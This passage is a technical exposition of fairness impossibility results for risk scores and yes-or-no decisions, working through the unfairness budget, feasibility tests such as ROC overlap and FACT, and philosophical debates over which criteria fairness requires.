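It remains to show that Var(Y) × (1 − m) is the mean squared error (MSE). Var(Y) × m equals Cov(Y, S), which equals Var(S) for a calibrated score, so Var(Y) × (1 − m) = Var(Y) − Var(S). This is the MSE of a calibrated score for a yes-or-no outcome, here 0.242 − 0.082 = 0.16. So B + C = MSE × d.

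### Accuracy and the size of the budget

The exact theorem follows from setting every violation to zero. MSE × d must then be zero too, so either the score is perfect or the base rates are equal.

The identity also limits what changing the score can achieve. Two scores with the same MSE on the same data have the same budget, so a change that preserves accuracy can only move violations from one criterion to another, while one that lowers accuracy increases the budget. If 0.8 and 0.2 in the running example are the best estimates the features allow, every other score has an MSE above 0.16, so any change to the score increases the budget.

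The method of Pleiss and colleagues, for example, replaces the scores of about 260 people in group A with their group's base rate. This narrows the gap in average scores among people with the outcome from 18 points to 13.2, but widens the gap among people without it from 8.5 points to 13.2. The MSE rises to 0.172, and the budget grows from 0.0298 to 0.0320.

The worst case among scores calibrated over the whole population gives everyone 0.41, the overall base rate. This score is perfectly balanced, and its entire budget of 0.045 is miscalibration.

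Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness are complements for yes-or-no outcomes. This is true of the total budget, but a more accurate score may still be worse for someone who cares mainly about balance. Replacing the constant score of 0.41 with the scores of 0.8 and 0.2 cuts the budget by a third but raises the imbalance from zero to 0.0298.

Ordinary training favors calibration over balance. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, proved that a score's miscalibration within groups is at most a constant times the square root of its excess error, which is the amount by which its error exceeds that of the best possible score given the features and the group. As a score approaches that optimum, its miscalibration approaches zero, and any unfairness that must remain takes the form of imbalance.

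### The budget of a yes-or-no decision

A similar constraint applies to yes-or-no decisions, with no need to assume calibration. Elzayn and Goldin turn a decision into a score by giving every flagged person the outcome rate of all flagged people, and every unflagged person the outcome rate of all unflagged people, which makes the score calibrated over the whole population. The score's miscalibration terms are the gaps between groups in precision and in false omission rate. Its imbalance terms are the gaps between groups in true and false positive rates, each multiplied by the overall precision minus the overall false omission rate.

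Applied to three of the decision rules from the running example, the identity gives the following (the last three columns add up to the budget):

| Decision rule | MSE | Budget | Precision and false omission gaps | True positive gap | False positive gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flag everyone at 0.8 | 0.160 | 0.0298 | 0 | 0.0176 | 0.0122 |
| Flag everyone at 0.8 in B, but only 270 of the 500 in A | 0.195 | 0.0363 | 0.0361 | −0.0034 | 0.0036 |
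| Flag everyone at 0.8, plus 80 people at 0.2 in B | 0.173 | 0.0322 | 0.0154 | 0.0131 | 0.0037 |

The lottery in group A met the example specification by moving almost the entire budget into the false omission rate, which the specification didn't mention. The budget also grew by 22%. A builder who sets ranges for only some of the terms should expect the rest of the budget to move into the other terms.

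The table gives the MSE of the derived score, which can differ sharply from ordinary accuracy. A rule that flagged exactly the people with a score of 0.2 would be right only 20% of the time, but its budget would still be 0.0298, because the derived score would give the flagged people 0.2 and everyone else 0.8, which corrects for the reversed flags.

### Limits of the total

The sum is signed, so violations in opposite directions cancel. Under the lottery, people in group A who have the outcome are less likely to be flagged than their counterparts in group B, while people in A who don't have it are more likely to be flagged. These gaps are 6.8 and 4.9 points, but their contributions to the sum, −0.0034 and 0.0036, nearly cancel. Miscalibration can cancel in the same way across scores. A sum near zero is therefore not evidence of fair treatment. Elzayn and Goldin don't defend such offsets as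 ethically acceptable. They suggest that a regulator who cares about the largest gap, or about the sum of absolute gaps, should minimise that quantity and treat the identity as a constraint.

Smola and Smola derive a related equation that also holds for uncalibrated scores. Let x and y again be a group's average scores among people with and without the outcome, and let z be the group's base rate minus its average score. Then

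(p_A − p_B) × [(1 − x_A) + y_A] = (z_A − z_B) + p_B(x_A − x_B) + (1 − p_B)(y_A − y_B).

If a flag counts as a score of 1 and no flag as 0, the left side for the lottery is 0.122 and the right side is 0.110 − 0.022 + 0.033. Taking the absolute value of each term on the right prevents cancellation and turns the equation into a lower bound. The absolute violations must add up to at least 0.122, and here they add up to 0.165.

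The weights can also leave a small group's treatment with almost no effect on the total. Suppose group A had 100 members instead of 1,000, with the same scores in the same proportions. The balance gaps would still be 18 and 8.5 points, and nobody in group A would be better off. But the budget would fall from 0.0298 to 0.0107, because there would be fewer people in A to compare with B. Comparing budgets is therefore a poor way to judge which system is fairer when the populations have different group sizes.

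The identity covers one attribute with two values, but an earlier bound by Liu and colleagues allows several groups. They measure imbalance as the average absolute distance, among people with the same outcome, between a group's mean score and the population's. For the best possible score, this imbalance is at least the share of the outcome's variance that the features and group leave unexplained, multiplied by the average absolute distance between a group's base rate and the overall base rate. In the running example, the bound is 0.66 × 0.09 ≈ 0.0595, which is twice the budget. The score's imbalance equals the bound.

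For squared error, Liu and colleagues extend the bound to other scores by subtracting twice the square root of the excess error. This version weakens quickly as the error grows. In the running example, if the MSE rose from 0.16 to 0.161, the bound would already be below zero and would rule nothing out.

It is usually easy to calibrate scores over the whole population on the data at hand by adjusting them after training. If the population later changes, this calibration can fail, and the identity in this form then no longer holds.

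### Experiments on benchmark data

Elzayn and Goldin tested the identity on four standard datasets. They compared black and white defendants in COMPAS, women and men in the Adult census data on income, and age groups in the other two datasets, which cover German loan applicants and customers of a Portuguese bank. The models could not use the group attribute. Elzayn and Goldin recalibrated every model with isotonic regression, which replaces raw scores with observed outcome rates while preserving their order.

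In the first experiment, logistic regression, decision tree, random forest and gradient boosting models each started with one feature and were then given more. The measured total followed the predicted line closely on all four datasets and shrank as the MSE fell. Since the identity holds algebraically, this mainly confirms that recalibrating the scores and sorting them into 20 bins gives usable estimates on samples of ordinary size. The more informative result is that adding features changed how the total was divided between miscalibration and imbalance, and sometimes changed a component's sign, so better models reduced the total without reducing every part of it.

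The second experiment covered nine settings of common mitigation methods from two software libraries, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. Some of the methods reweight the training data, some impose a fairness constraint during training, and others adjust the scores or decisions after training. Methods that reduced one kind of violation tended to increase the other. They also tended to lower accuracy, which enlarged the budget.

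Elzayn and Goldin then added a penalty for imbalance to logistic regression. As they raised the penalty, imbalance fell, but miscalibration grew and so did their total. When they penalised imbalance only among people with the outcome, imbalance among people without it also improved on some datasets. On COMPAS, it shifted enough to change sign.

More training data does not solve the problem either. Liu and colleagues trained logistic regression on growing samples of the Adult data, repeating each step with ten random training sets. Prediction error fell, and so did the difference between groups in what a score means, which approached zero for race, but the imbalance did not shrink. Better features are more promising, since they can lower the error of the best possible score. Bell and colleagues likewise found in *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) that several criteria are easier to meet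 approximately when a model performs better.

### Why numerical outcomes can escape the conflict

Some models predict a quantity, such as income or the cost of a patient's care. Calibration then means that people with a prediction of s have an average outcome of s, and balance means that people with the same actual outcome get the same average prediction in each group. Most of the derivation still holds, but the budget becomes

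Cov(E[G | Y], Y − E[S | Y]).

This is the covariance between group A's share of the people at each outcome level and the average prediction error at that level. A yes-or-no outcome has only two levels, so the covariance can be zero only if one of these quantities is the same at both. With many levels, positive and negative terms can cancel, so the covariance can be zero even when both quantities vary.

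Elzayn and Goldin construct a case in which they cancel completely. The outcome is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the only feature shows whether it lies in the lower or upper half. The best prediction is 0.25 for the lower half and 0.75 for the upper half. Group A makes up 10% of people in the lower half and 90% in the upper half. Within each half, group membership is unrelated to the outcome.

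Both criteria hold exactly, even though the average outcomes are far apart, at 0.7 in group A and 0.3 in group B, and the predictions are imperfect, with an MSE of about 0.021. The predictions are calibrated within groups, because people with a prediction of 0.75 have an average outcome of 0.75 in either group. They are also balanced, because two people with the same outcome are in the same half and get the same prediction. Within each half, the errors run from −0.25 to 0.25 and average zero, while group A's share is constant, so their covariance is zero.

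The escape depends on how the decision maker defines the outcome, because the conflict can return when a quantity is reduced to a yes or a no. Suppose a bank uses the same feature to predict only whether the outcome exceeds 0.75. The best score is then 0 for the lower half and 0.5 for the upper half. This score is calibrated in both groups, but among people whose outcome is 0.75 or less, it averages 0.41 in group A and 0.03 in group B.

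Elzayn and Goldin also give conditions under which the impossibility holds again for the quantity itself. Suppose the predictions are calibrated over the whole population, group A's share never falls, or never rises, as the outcome rises, and the average prediction never changes by more than the outcome does. Then no prediction can meet both criteria at every level unless it is perfect or group membership is unrelated to the outcome. The third assumption means the average error, Y − E[S | Y], never falls as the outcome rises. Two quantities that each move in only one direction as the outcome rises have zero covariance only if one of them is constant.

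The constructed case violates that assumption because the average prediction jumps from 0.25 to 0.75 as the outcome crosses 0.5. Such a jump requires a feature that detects without error which side of 0.5 the outcome falls on. Noisy features usually pull predictions towards the average, so the assumption is plausible for many ordinary models, but a builder would have to check it for each one.

Accuracy is also a weaker guide to the budget when the prediction is numerical. Reducing the random scatter of predictions among people with the same outcome lowers the MSE but leaves the budget unchanged, and some other improvements in accuracy can increase the budget. The MSE still limits the size of the budget, which cannot exceed the MSE's square root times the standard deviation of group A's share across outcome levels. In the constructed case this limit is 0.058, although the budget is zero.

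## Working out which combinations of targets a given score can reach

The unfairness budget gives the total violation that a score must have, but a builder with a list of target ranges needs to know whether any decision rule can meet them all. For a given score, the builder can calculate this from each person's group, score and outcome in a sample that was not used for training.

### Where the groups' error rates can meet

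A decision rule gives each group a false positive rate (FPR) and a true positive rate (TPR), which are the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a point on a graph. Flagging nobody puts a group at (0, 0), and flagging everyone puts it at (1, 1). As the threshold falls from the highest score to the lowest, the point moves between these corners along the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A rule that chooses at random between two thresholds can reach any point on the straight line between their points on the curve. Rules of this kind can therefore reach every point between the diagonal, which represents flagging at random, and the ROC curve with any dents bridged by straight lines.

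In the running example each curve has a single bend, at the plain threshold. The bend is at (20%, 80%) in group A and at (5.9%, 50%) in group B. Equal error rates mean that both groups sit at the same point, so Hardt and colleagues look for that point where the two regions overlap. The upper edge of the overlap follows whichever curve is lower. Up to its bend, A's curve is

TPR = 4 × FPR,

and beyond its bend, B's curve is

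TPR = 0.469 + 0.531 × FPR.

The two lines cross at a false positive rate of 0.469/3.469, or 13.5%, and a true positive rate of 54.1%. At that point, the rule flags 338 of the 500 people in A with a score of 0.8. In B it flags all 200 people with a score of 0.8 and 65 of the 800 with a score of 0.2. Precision is 80% in A (270 of 338) but 65% in B (173 of 265), and overall accuracy falls from 80% to 73.2%.

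The crossing is the most accurate rule with equal error rates. It also has the lowest weighted error of these rules, as long as a false positive is weighted between 0.37 and 2.8 times as heavily as a false negative. Outside that range, flagging everyone or flagging nobody has the lowest weighted error of these rules.

Because the lower curve sets the limit, the group that the score predicts worst determines how good the rule can be. Equal opportunity is easier to reach because the two points need only be at the same height. If the score is continuous, setting a different threshold for each group achieves this without a lottery.

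If one score cannot meet a set of targets, another model sometimes can. Hardt and colleagues proved that if a score is the best possible estimate from the features and group membership, the best rule under any criterion that depends only on group, outcome and decision can be built from that score and the group. If such a score cannot meet the targets, no model with the same features can. A score close to the best possible one gives a nearly optimal rule with equal error rates. If the two scores' ROC curves never differ by more than one percentage point along either axis at the same threshold, the extra loss is at most about 0.028, where the loss from a single error is at most 1.

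### Testing a list of ranges

Ranges leave more room than exact equality. Suppose a specification allows gaps of at most 5 points in the false positive rate, the false negative rate and precision. The earlier lottery that flagged 270 people in A fails it, because the false negative rates differ by 6.8 points. A rule with a true positive rate of 50% in both groups can pass:

| | Group A | Group B | Gap (points) |
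| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True positives | 250 of 500 | 160 of 320 | |
| False positives | 62.5 of 500 | 53.3 of 680 | |
| True positive rate | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| False positive rate | 12.5% | 7.8% | 4.7 |
| Precision | 80% | 75% | 5 |
| False omission rate | 36.4% | 20.3% | 16 |

The plain threshold would give B only 40 false positives, a rate of 5.9%, which is too far below A's. The rule in the table is therefore deliberately less accurate in B, where it leaves about 4 people with a score of 0.8 unflagged and flags about 18 with a score of 0.2. Its overall accuracy is 73.7%. A slightly better rule flags 325 people with a score of 0.8 in A, and in B it flags all 200 people with that score plus 18 with a score of 0.2. Its overall accuracy is 74.2%, the highest these ranges allow.

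A fourth range might require a true positive rate of at least 70% in both groups. Group B would then need 224 true positives, of which people with a score of 0.8 supply 160. The other 64 must come from people with a score of 0.2. Only one in five people with that score has the outcome, so the rule has to flag at least 320 of them. B then has at least 296 false positives and a precision of at most 224/520, or 43.1%. Half of group A has the outcome, so even random flagging gives a precision of 50% there. The gap in precision is at least 6.9 points, so the specification fails.

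A rule could push A's precision below 50% by flagging people without the outcome more often than people with it, but the other ranges prevent this. To bring A's precision down to 48.1%, the rule would have to flag at least 75.6% of the people in A without the outcome, and therefore at least 70.6% of those in B. Even if B's true positive rate were five points above A's, B's precision could then be no higher than 33.3%, so A's could be no higher than 38.3%. That would require at least 563 false positives in A, which has only 500 people without the outcome.

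With 5-point gaps, the highest floor that this score can meet in both groups is a true positive rate of about 51%.

Real scores have many values, so a computer has to do the search. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, turn it into a series of linear programs, which are optimisation problems with straight-line constraints that standard software solves exactly. Limits on error rates and flagging rates are already linear in each group's two coordinates. Limits on the precision gap between groups are not, because precision is a ratio. But if all groups must have a precision within 5 points of each other, some central value must lie within 2.5 points of every group's precision. Fixing this centre, say at 77.5%, makes the condition linear: true positives must be at least three times and at most four times the false positives.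 The search repeats this for a grid of centres. If none works, the specification is infeasible for that score, unless a workable centre lies between the grid points.

Jiang and Dobriban limited the gaps between groups in flagging rate, true positive rate, false positive rate and precision to 5 points each, all at the same time. On COMPAS data, accuracy fell from 68% to 61%. A comparison rule with access to the test outcomes reached only 62%, so most of the loss came from the specification and the score rather than the method. On US census income data with five groups, accuracy fell from 79% to 69%. As in the table above, much of the conflict shifted to the false omission rate, which had no limit. Its gap grew from 3 points to 15 on COMPAS and from 8 to 23 on the income data.

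When they also limited the false omission rate, they often found no solution with limits of 5 points. So they dropped the limits on flagging rates and false positive rates and widened the others to 10 points. On the income data, accuracy then fell to 57%, and the gap in false positive rates reached 57 points.

A rule that passes on one sample may fail on the next. In the experiments with 5-point limits, the precision gap on new data averaged 7 points on both datasets. A builder who needs a gap of at most 5 points in use should therefore set a tighter limit in the calculation, which makes the specification harder to meet.

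### Putting the whole confusion matrix into one problem

Some specifications fail whatever the score, and a builder can detect these before training anything. Kim, Chen and Talwalkar (2020), in *FACT*, describe a method that does this with nothing more than the size and base rate of each group. It lists the four cells of each group's confusion matrix in one vector of eight numbers and divides them by the total number of people. For the plain threshold in the running example the vector is

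z = (400, 100, 100, 400, 160, 160, 40, 640)/2000,

with true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives in that order, first for A and then for B. In each group, the number of people with the outcome and the number without it are fixed. These four totals leave four numbers free, namely the true positives and false positives in each group.

Most fairness criteria become short equations in z. Demographic parity is linear. As the groups here have equal sizes, it requires TP_A + FP_A − TP_B − FP_B = 0. Equal true positive rates, equal false positive rates and the two balance conditions are linear too. Equal precision is quadratic, because it multiplies cells from different groups:

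TP_A × FP_B − TP_B × FP_A = 0.

The plain threshold satisfies it, since 400 × 40 = 160 × 100. For linear criteria, stacked as the rows of a matrix **A**, the method looks for the z that minimises

(error rate)² + λ‖**A**z‖²,

where ‖**A**z‖² is the sum of the squared violations. At λ = 0 only accuracy counts. As λ grows, fairness dominates, and in the limit the criteria become a system of equations. If no vector of non-negative cells solves the system, the criteria are incompatible for those groups.

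Kim and colleagues used this to recover the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues for scores with two values. Calibration with the values 0.8 and 0.2 fixes all eight cells. In group A, for example, the number of true positives must be

0.8 × (500 − 0.2 × 1000)/(0.8 − 0.2) = 400.

Any further criterion then holds only if these cells happen to satisfy it. When base rates differ, adding equal true positive rates requires the lower score value to be 0, and adding equal false positive rates requires the higher one to be 1. These results are stricter than those of Pleiss and colleagues, who could combine calibration with one error constraint because their method gives some people in group A a third score, 0.5.

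This version of the test is model-agnostic, meaning that it treats every possible confusion matrix as attainable, including a perfect predictor's. The specification with the 70% floor passes, because a perfect predictor has no gaps and a true positive rate of 100%. Its targets are therefore logically compatible, and although the running example's score cannot meet them, a score built from better features could. The model-specific version adds an existing classifier's ROC regions as constraints, so it tests only what that classifier can reach.

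On the Adult income data, Kim and colleagues report that accuracy starts to fall only once the equalized odds gap is below 0.01. But their method scales each gap by the groups' shares of the data, so a large gap can produce a small number. In the running example, the 30-point gap in true positive rates becomes only 0.012, even before the method squares it. Such numbers need to be converted back into percentage points before a builder can treat them as limits.

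### Equal precision and equal false omission rates

Some builders care more that a flag means the same thing in every group than that error rates match. Precision and the false omission rate are the natural measures for them. A single threshold on a calibrated score does not always equalise these two measures across groups, so Benger and Ligett map every pair of values that a group can reach.

Write p for precision, q for the false omission rate and μ for the share of the group that the rule flags. The group's base rate π is a weighted average of the outcome rates among flagged and unflagged people:

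π = μp + (1 − μ)q.

For a fixed μ, all reachable pairs therefore lie on a straight line through (π, π), the point that represents random flagging. The far end of the line comes from flagging people from the highest score down, choosing at random among those with the last score if needed. Mixing in random decisions moves the pair back towards (π, π). Across all values of μ, these line segments make up the region of reachable pairs.

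With only two score values, as in the running example, the region is a rectangle. Group A can reach precisions from 50% to 80% and false omission rates from 20% to 50%. Group B can reach precisions from 32% to 80% and false omission rates from 20% to 32%. The plain threshold puts both groups at the best corner, with 80% precision and a 20% false omission rate, so it satisfies sufficiency.

A third score value breaks this. Take the earlier example in which the first group has 300 people with a score of 0.9 and 100 with 0.6, and the second has 100 and 300. Add 600 people with a score of 0.2 to each group. The thresholds then give:

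| Lowest score flagged | First group: precision / false omission rate | Second group: precision / false omission rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 90% / 25.7% | 90% / 33.3% |
| 0.6 | 82.5% / 20% | 67.5% / 20% |

Neither threshold equalises both rates. Benger and Ligett's algorithm traces the edge of the area where the groups' regions overlap and picks the best point on it. Here the most accurate point both groups can reach is (67.5%, 20%). The second group keeps its threshold of 0.6, so nobody in it gets a different decision. In the first group, the rule flags all 400 people who score 0.6 or more and 126 of the 600 people who score 0.2, chosen by lottery. Accuracy in the first group falls from 81% to 73.4%. The change makes a flag mean the same in both groups by making flags in the first group less reliable.

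Some rules that satisfy sufficiency come closer to equal error rates than others. Benger and Ligett measure the distance by comparing each group's error rates with those of the whole population and averaging the differences. They prove that the closest rule also lies on the edge of the overlap, so the same algorithm finds it. In the running example, the closest rule is the plain threshold.

In the example with three scores, the closest rule and the most accurate rule differ. The closest rule flags everyone with a score of 0.9 in the second group, but only 206 of the 300 in the first. Compared with the most accurate rule, it reduces the gap in false positive rates from 10 points to 2, but increases the gap in true positive rates from 10 points to 18 and lowers accuracy from 74.2% to 70.2%. Because the distance is an average, a builder who cares about the larger gap would prefer the most accurate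 rule.

Benger and Ligett's algorithm lost little accuracy on some of the real data they tried. They used FICO credit scores to predict who would repay. The most accurate rule without a fairness constraint had a precision of 91% for white borrowers and 79% for black borrowers, with false omission rates of 20% and 13%. Their algorithm gave both groups a precision of 91% and a false omission rate of 23%, and accuracy fell from 88.2% to 86.8%. On Californian income data, accuracy fell by about a quarter of a percentage point, and gaps of less than half a point remained between groups because the scores were only approximately calibrated.

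On COMPAS, the most accurate rule flagged black defendants with a score of 5 or more out of 10. For white defendants, no threshold worked, even with random decisions at one score, so the rule had to make some decisions at random across the range of scores. For this test, Benger and Ligett had to treat the COMPAS scores as calibrated within each group, which is only approximately true.

The method also gets harder to use as the number of groups grows, because the regions for all the groups must share a point. If they don't, the only rules that satisfy sufficiency make the same decision about everyone in at least one group.

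### Dropping some of the criteria

The calculations so far take the specification as given, but a builder who finds it infeasible can ask how many criteria any rule could satisfy exactly. In *Maximal Fairness*, Defrance and De Bie (2023) examined every combination of seven criteria for yes-or-no decisions in two groups. Six of the criteria each require one measure to be equal across the groups: flagging rate, true positive rate, false positive rate, precision, false omission rate or accuracy. The seventh, treatment equality, requires the same ratio of false negatives to false positives in each group.

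They call a combination possible if, across a range of different base rates, every cell of both confusion matrices can vary while the criteria hold. This excludes combinations that need equal base rates or an empty cell, such as no false positives. By this definition, all 21 pairs are possible, but only 5 of the 35 triples are, and no set of four is. Seven of the pairs and all five possible triples are maximal, meaning that no other criterion can be added to them.

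The five possible triples offer less choice than their number suggests. One combines equal flagging rates with equal true and false positive rates. When base rates differ, only an uninformative rule can meet all three, as the conflict between independence and separation implies. This triple counts as possible only because the definition does not require a rule to be useful. Two other triples each contain a criterion that the other two imply. Equal true positive rates fix the ratio of false negatives to true positives, and equal precision fixes the ratio of false positives to true positives, so together they imply treatment equality. Equal false positive rates and equal false omission rates also imply treatment equality.

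That leaves two triples that add something. The first combines equal precision, equal false omission rates and equal accuracy, which is possible if precision and the false omission rate add up to 100%. The plain threshold in the running example achieves this, with 80% precision, a 20% false omission rate and 80% accuracy in both groups. The second combines equal true positive rates, equal false positive rates and equal accuracy. If base rates differ, it requires the false positive rate to equal the false negative rate. In the running example, the best such rule has both rates at 34.7%, which gives 65.3% accuracy in each group, but precision is 65% in A and 47% in B.

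Defrance and De Bie assume exact equality and do not consider which combinations a given score can reach. Their list therefore helps rule out impossible specifications, but a combination on the list still has to pass the ROC test.

### Separating the score from the decision

Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem applies several criteria to one score, and Chouldechova's identity applies several to one set of decisions. In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) require only the score to be calibrated and only the decisions to have equal error rates. The decision maker applies the same cutoff to both groups.

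A set of decisions can come from a calibrated score with cutoff c exactly when, in each group, precision is at least c and the false omission rate is below c. In one direction, if everyone flagged has a calibrated score of at least c, then at least a share c of them have the outcome. For the other direction, we can give each flagged person a score equal to their group's precision, and each unflagged person a score equal to their group's false omission rate. This score is calibrated within groups, and the cutoff separates its two values in each group.

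In the running example, the construction starts with the rule at the ROC crossing, where both groups have a false positive rate of 13.5% and a true positive rate of 54.1%. Flagged people get a score of 0.80 in A and 0.65 in B, and unflagged people get 0.35 in A and 0.20 in B. This score is calibrated in both groups, and a cutoff of 0.5 gives them equal error rates. The theorem still holds because the new score fails balance. People with the outcome average 0.59 in A and 0.44 in B.

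This loses information and raises the mean squared error from 0.16 to 0.191, which also enlarges the unfairness budget. Reich and Vijaykumar's algorithm loses less information by looking for the most accurate calibrated score that produces the chosen error rates, but it still has to randomise some scores.

The result also depends on the cutoff. With the constructed score, any cutoff between about 0.35 and 0.65 gives equal error rates, but a cutoff of 0.7 would flag people in A and nobody in B. No other score based on the same data could fix this at a cutoff of 0.7, except one that leads the decision maker to flag nobody. The method therefore assumes that the builder knows roughly what the cutoff will be. It also assumes that the decision maker has no better score, because a lender who could see the original scores would have a reason to ignore the new ones.

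On COMPAS, with a cutoff of 0.54, Reich and Vijaykumar removed the difference in error rates between black and white defendants while keeping the scores calibrated. In a second test, they used US survey data to predict whether people would be able to pay their rent, mortgage and bills. Here they equalised only the true positive rates, between people with and without education beyond secondary school. The rates moved from 79.5% and 66.1% to 72.7% for both groups. The lender's loss, which weighted false positives ten times as heavily as false negatives, rose from 0.517 to 0.532. Equalising true positive rates without requiring calibration gave the same loss. Leaving out sensitive features instead raised the loss to 0.591 and lowered the true positive rates to 60.3% and 51.8%.

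After this procedure, precision and false omission rates still differ between groups, as Chouldechova's identity requires. A judge who learns only that a defendant is "high risk" would have to interpret that label differently for each group, even though the score itself means the same in both.

### Letting base rates respond to the rule

All of these methods treat base rates as fixed properties of the population. For some decisions, such as tax audits, people choose the outcome, and their choice can depend on how the authority treats them. Penn and Patty (2026) model this case in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*. In their model, the positive class is people who comply with a requirement, and a positive decision is favourable, such as no audit.

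Complying costs each person some amount c, which varies from person to person and may even be negative for people who prefer to comply. A favourable decision is worth r, which Penn and Patty call the stakes. People who comply get the favourable decision with probability TPR, and people who don't comply get it with probability FPR. A person therefore complies if

c ≤ r × (TPR − FPR).

The base rate is the share of the group whose costs are below this limit, so the authority can change that share by changing the stakes.

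The authority first equalises the error rates with a lottery, as in the ROC method. It then sets each group's stakes so that the same share of each complies. The groups now have equal base rates and equal error rates, so their confusion matrices are identical and their precision is equal. Penn and Patty prove that, under their assumptions, this is always possible for two groups without discouraging anyone from complying.

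But the stakes may have to differ between groups. Suppose the costs of complying follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, with a mean of 0 in the first group and 1 in the second. Without any incentive, 50% of the first group and 16% of the second comply. If the rule has a true positive rate of 75% and a false positive rate of 25%, the authority can raise compliance in the second group to 50% by making the favourable decision worth 2 units there and nothing in the first group. Larger stakes would also work if the second group's remained 2 units higher. When costs are higher throughout one group's distribution, as they are here, equal stakes cannot equalise both precision and error rates.

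Equal stakes can work if the cost distributions cross. If the first group's costs have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, 84% of each group has a cost below 2, so stakes of 4 in both groups give equal compliance. But if the second group's mean is −1, the distributions cross at a cost of −2. The authority would have to penalise compliance until only 16% of each group complied, which would satisfy both statistical criteria but defeat the purpose of the rule.

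The model requires that people know how the rule will treat them and can still change the outcome it predicts, so Penn and Patty exclude past crimes and medical diagnoses. The authority also has to know how costs are distributed in each group, which it cannot observe directly, and the law has to allow different consequences for the same decision. The result is a proof with invented numbers, so it does not show that any real audit or benefit system could equalise base rates this way.

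## Arguments about which criteria fairness requires

The proofs and calculations show that a builder usually cannot satisfy every criterion at once. This is a moral dilemma only if fairness requires each of them. If a perfectly fair predictor could violate a criterion, fairness does not require that criterion, and a builder can give it up without necessarily treating anyone unfairly.

### People, coins and rooms

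In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) imagines a population in which each person is randomly given a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and randomly assigned to room A or room B. An algorithm has to predict whose coin will land heads. It uses the number on each person's coin as their score, and predicts heads if the number exceeds 0.5. Hedden considers this algorithm perfectly fair, since it uses the only relevant feature and ignores the rooms, and no other method predicts as well.

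Suppose room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125, while room B has 10 people with 0.6 and 10 with 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels predict, ten of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. Hedden lists eleven criteria from the literature. The algorithm satisfies calibration within groups but violates the other ten, which require these measures to be equal:

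| Measure | Room A | Room B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average score, people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score, people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |
| Share of "tails" predictions that are right | 87.5% | 60% |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Overall error rate | 20% | 40% |
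| Share predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| Predicted heads divided by actual heads | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Hedden concludes that none of these ten criteria is necessary for fairness. Because equal precision is one of them, his argument undercuts both Northpointe's defence of COMPAS and ProPublica's criticism of its error rates.

The coin case shows only that calibration passes this test, not that fairness requires it. Hedden's argument for requiring it is that the same score would otherwise be evidence of different risks in different groups, which seems to amount to treating people differently because of their group. But calibration can itself require using group membership. Suppose the coins have no labels, and all anyone knows is that every coin in room A has a 10% chance of heads and every coin in room B a 30% chance. The only calibrated score then depends on the room. Hedden would be inclined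 to accept this rather than give up calibration.

### Replies to the coin case

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, accept that some fair predictions violate the ten criteria, but argue that most predictions about people are different from these. Tossing a coin many times shows its chance of heads. A court cannot release the same defendant repeatedly to measure the risk, so it estimates the risk from what similar defendants did. An insurer could base a driver's premium on that driver's own record or on a model trained on many drivers. Under the model, a careful driver may pay more because other people of the same age drive badly.

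Viganò and colleagues consider the second method wrong unless something outweighs the wrong, because it treats the driver as an example of a type. The usual justification is an overall benefit, such as less crime. They suggest that this benefit may be enough only if the harm from wrong predictions is proportionate across groups, which equalized odds might ensure.

This allows for error-rate criteria but does not establish any of them. Hedden's second version of the case is harder to answer this way. It replaces the coins with any behaviour, such as reoffending, and the labels with scores from any calibrated algorithm, including one trained on other people's records. If the people then go into two rooms at random, the error rates may differ between the rooms, but the algorithm treats nobody unfairly because of their room.

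The random rooms are a weaker part of the argument. Two large rooms filled at random would be almost identical, so a big gap in error rates would be a fluke. Real groups differ for reasons that include past injustice, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes several philosophers who think this matters. Lazar and Stone call a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and the builder could improve that accuracy without unreasonably worsening predictions for others. Grant points out that poor people who would repay a loan often lack the features that would show it, such as an address in a wealthier area. Neither point refutes Hedden's claim about what fairness requires in every possible case, but a court needs to know what it requires for the groups the court actually deals with.

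### The threshold objection to error rates

The coins illustrate an older objection to error rates, which Ian Ayres raised in 2002 about policing and Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel applied to algorithms in 2018. As Hedden explains it, a fair rule treats marginal cases alike, so the least risky person a court flags in each group should have the same risk. A single threshold on an accurate score achieves this. But error rates also depend on people far from the threshold. The same rule makes more mistakes in room B because all the coins there are close calls, while most coins in room A are clear cases.

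The threshold also reflects how the court weighs the two kinds of mistake. Flagging a person with a score of s results in a false positive with probability 1 − s, and not flagging them results in a false negative with probability s. If a false positive is k times as bad as a false negative, the court should flag the person when

s > k/(1 + k).

A threshold of 0.5 gives equal weight to convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one. The jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Counting a wrongful conviction as ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal raises the threshold to 0.91. If the score is calibrated in both groups, a court that uses one threshold weighs mistakes the same way for everyone, even when the groups' error rates differ.

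Error rates can also change when the court treats everyone as before. In the running example, suppose the police arrest another 1,000 low-risk people from group A, each with a score of 0.2. Of these, 200 have the outcome, and the court flags none of the 1,000. The extra arrests remove most of the disparity in error rates between the groups. Group A's false positive rate falls from 20% to 7.7%, close to group B's 5.9%, and its false negative rate rises from 20% to 43%, close to group B's 50%.

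In a summary of his work in the blog post *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, Goel warns that requiring equal error rates can harm the groups it is meant to protect. In the running example, the most accurate rule with equal error rates leaves 162 people in group A with a score of 0.8 unflagged, and about 130 of them have the outcome. If the outcome is a violent crime and most victims also belong to group A, that group suffers much of the harm.

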